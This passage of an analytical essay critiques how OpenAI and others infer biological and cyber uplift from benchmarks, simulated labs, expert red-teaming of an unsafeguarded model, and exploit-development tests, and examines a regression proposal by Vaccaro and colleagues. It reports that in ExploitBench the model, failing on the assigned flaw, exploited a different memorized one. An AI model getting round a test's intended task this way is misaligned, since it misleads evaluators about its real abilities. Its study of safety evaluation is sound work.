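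Bio-Probe tests whether a model can predict which hypotheses an experiment will support. OpenAI collected 21 unpublished results from seven academics. The model reads about each experiment and a hypothesis, then estimates the probability that the result supports it. Because the results are private, the model can't have memorised them. With only 21 results, though, a fairly good score could be luck. Someone tossing a coin would get at least 14 right about one time in ten. To infer uplift, one would also need to know how well researchers predict such results themselves, because a model's forecast doesn't help a researcher who would have made the same one.

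In EUREKA-Bench, the model must invent and program new methods for prediction problems in computational biology. OpenAI grades each method's accuracy separately from its novelty, so a standard method that works well doesn't count as creative. The company runs the benchmark because it worries that scientific creativity could open up dangerous lines of research that are hard to anticipate. That worry is plausible, but there are many steps between a clever prediction method and a person causing harm.

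Sequitur Research tested how much of a laboratory project the model could carry out in simulation. The project involved three harmless organisms and would have taken several weeks in a real laboratory. The model had to design the experiment, operate instruments, recover from mistakes and interpret the data, with no human guidance after the start. This test is closer than the design tests to the part of the Critical threshold about completing a project without human intervention. It provides less evidence about novices, because the simulated laboratory was advanced and well resourced. OpenAI says it does not yet have a threshold for "concerning uplift", and the test had no user whose uplift could be measured.

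A fourth exercise did involve people. OpenAI invited two leading experts in pandemic science to get dangerous ideas from a version of the model without safeguards, using short, open-ended prompts to imitate someone without specialist knowledge. They reported that the model "shows weakness in our tests of open-ended biological threat ideation". The exercise had no comparison group, and experts are imperfect stand-ins for novices. Experts can recognise a good idea, which makes the model look more useful than it would be to a novice, but the simple prompts stopped them from getting as much out of it as they otherwise could.

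### Cybersecurity needs fewer assumptions

OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) describes the company's first general-purpose model with safeguards for the High cyber level. OpenAI released that model in March, and GPT-6 Astra reached the Critical level six months later.

The most relevant evidence came from tests in which OpenAI's own experts supervised the model but could not give it ideas or steer its research. Uplift trials also measure the person's contribution, but OpenAI removed it here because the threshold concerns what the model does alone. Astra found unknown flaws in a widely used browser and built a working attack in 29 hours. That version of the browser lacked some protections, so the experts asked for an attack on the official release, which took 12 more hours. Astra also broke into a hardened operating system within 12 hours.

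These results are much more direct evidence about the threshold than answers to biology questions are about the ability to build a weapon. Some inference is still needed, because the threshold refers to "many" hardened critical systems and the supervised tests covered a browser and an operating system. The outside firm Irregular found that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. OpenAI chose the more cautious reading of this mixed evidence.

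The public benchmarks were less useful. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, in which a model turns known flaws into working attacks, but OpenAI suspects that Astra had memorized some of the flaws. In one case, it failed to exploit the flaw it was given and used a different one from memory. OpenAI therefore built a second version from flaws disclosed after Astra's knowledge cutoff, and Astra still did much better than its predecessor.

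### Predicting uplift from benchmarks

OpenAI makes the step from score to uplift by judgement. Vaccaro and colleagues propose to estimate it from data, with a regression fitted to earlier human trials:

U ~ β₁BM₁ + β₂BM₂ + … + βₙBMₙ

Here U is the uplift ratio, each BM is a model's score on one benchmark, and each β is how much the ratio tends to change when that score rises by one point. Suppose earlier trials showed the ratio rising by 0.03 for each point on a virology test. If a model scoring 40% had a ratio of 1.8, a new model scoring 60% would have a predicted ratio of 2.4. The developer would run a human trial only as a spot check, or when the prediction passed a limit set in advance. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest different benchmarks for different kinds of harm, since the skills that predict biological uplift may not predict cyber uplift.

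The idea is sound in principle and would at least test OpenAI's assumption, but there is currently hardly any data to fit it to. Of the nine entries in Vaccaro and colleagues' table of public studies, four give no uplift ratio, four give no sample size, and data are available for only one. Only RAND's study and OpenAI's trial of GPT-4 give both a ratio and a sample size.

Even with complete data, the regression would have a deeper problem, because benchmark scores describe only the model and an uplift ratio also depends on the participants, the task and the control group. The table lists Anthropic's ratios for Claude Sonnet 3.7 as 2.1 in one planning trial, 1.5 in another and 1.32 on a virology task. The model's benchmark scores were the same each time, so the regression would have to predict a single ratio for all three. Ratios in more recent trials range even more widely, from 0.79 in Active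 Site's laboratory to about 3.5 for novices answering questions. A regression could include the task and the type of participant, but it would then need many more trials.

New models also tend to score higher than any model in the earlier trials, so the regression would have to extrapolate. Once models score 100% on a benchmark, the regression would predict the same uplift for every later model.

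Vaccaro and colleagues want similar evidence for proxy tasks, but they are inconsistent about how much is enough. In the main text, they say results on a proxy should explain more than 25% of the variation in results on similar tasks, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.5. In the appendix, they accept a correlation of 0.25, which explains only about 6% of the variation and is a very weak basis for a release decision.

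Other companies also rely on indirect evidence. Vaccaro and colleagues note that Google promised in its 2025 safety framework to track its models' help with "high impact cyber attacks". To assess CBRN risk from some earlier Gemini models, Google had experts judge whether the models could accurately answer 50 adversarial questions. This tested the models' capability but did not measure what people could do without them.

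Fuller reports would help outsiders check such inferences. The STREAM standard calls for developers to publish what each chemical or biological test measures, how they ran it and how the result affected their decision, because model reports often omit details needed to judge the evidence. OpenAI's account of GPT-6 Astra covers the first two well, giving the number of questions, the source of each expert baseline and the scores with and without refusals. It is weaker on the decision, because OpenAI doesn't say how many of the four tests a model has to pass to count as High. Astra passed three, or two if refusals count as wrong answers, and readers can't tell whether two would have been enough.
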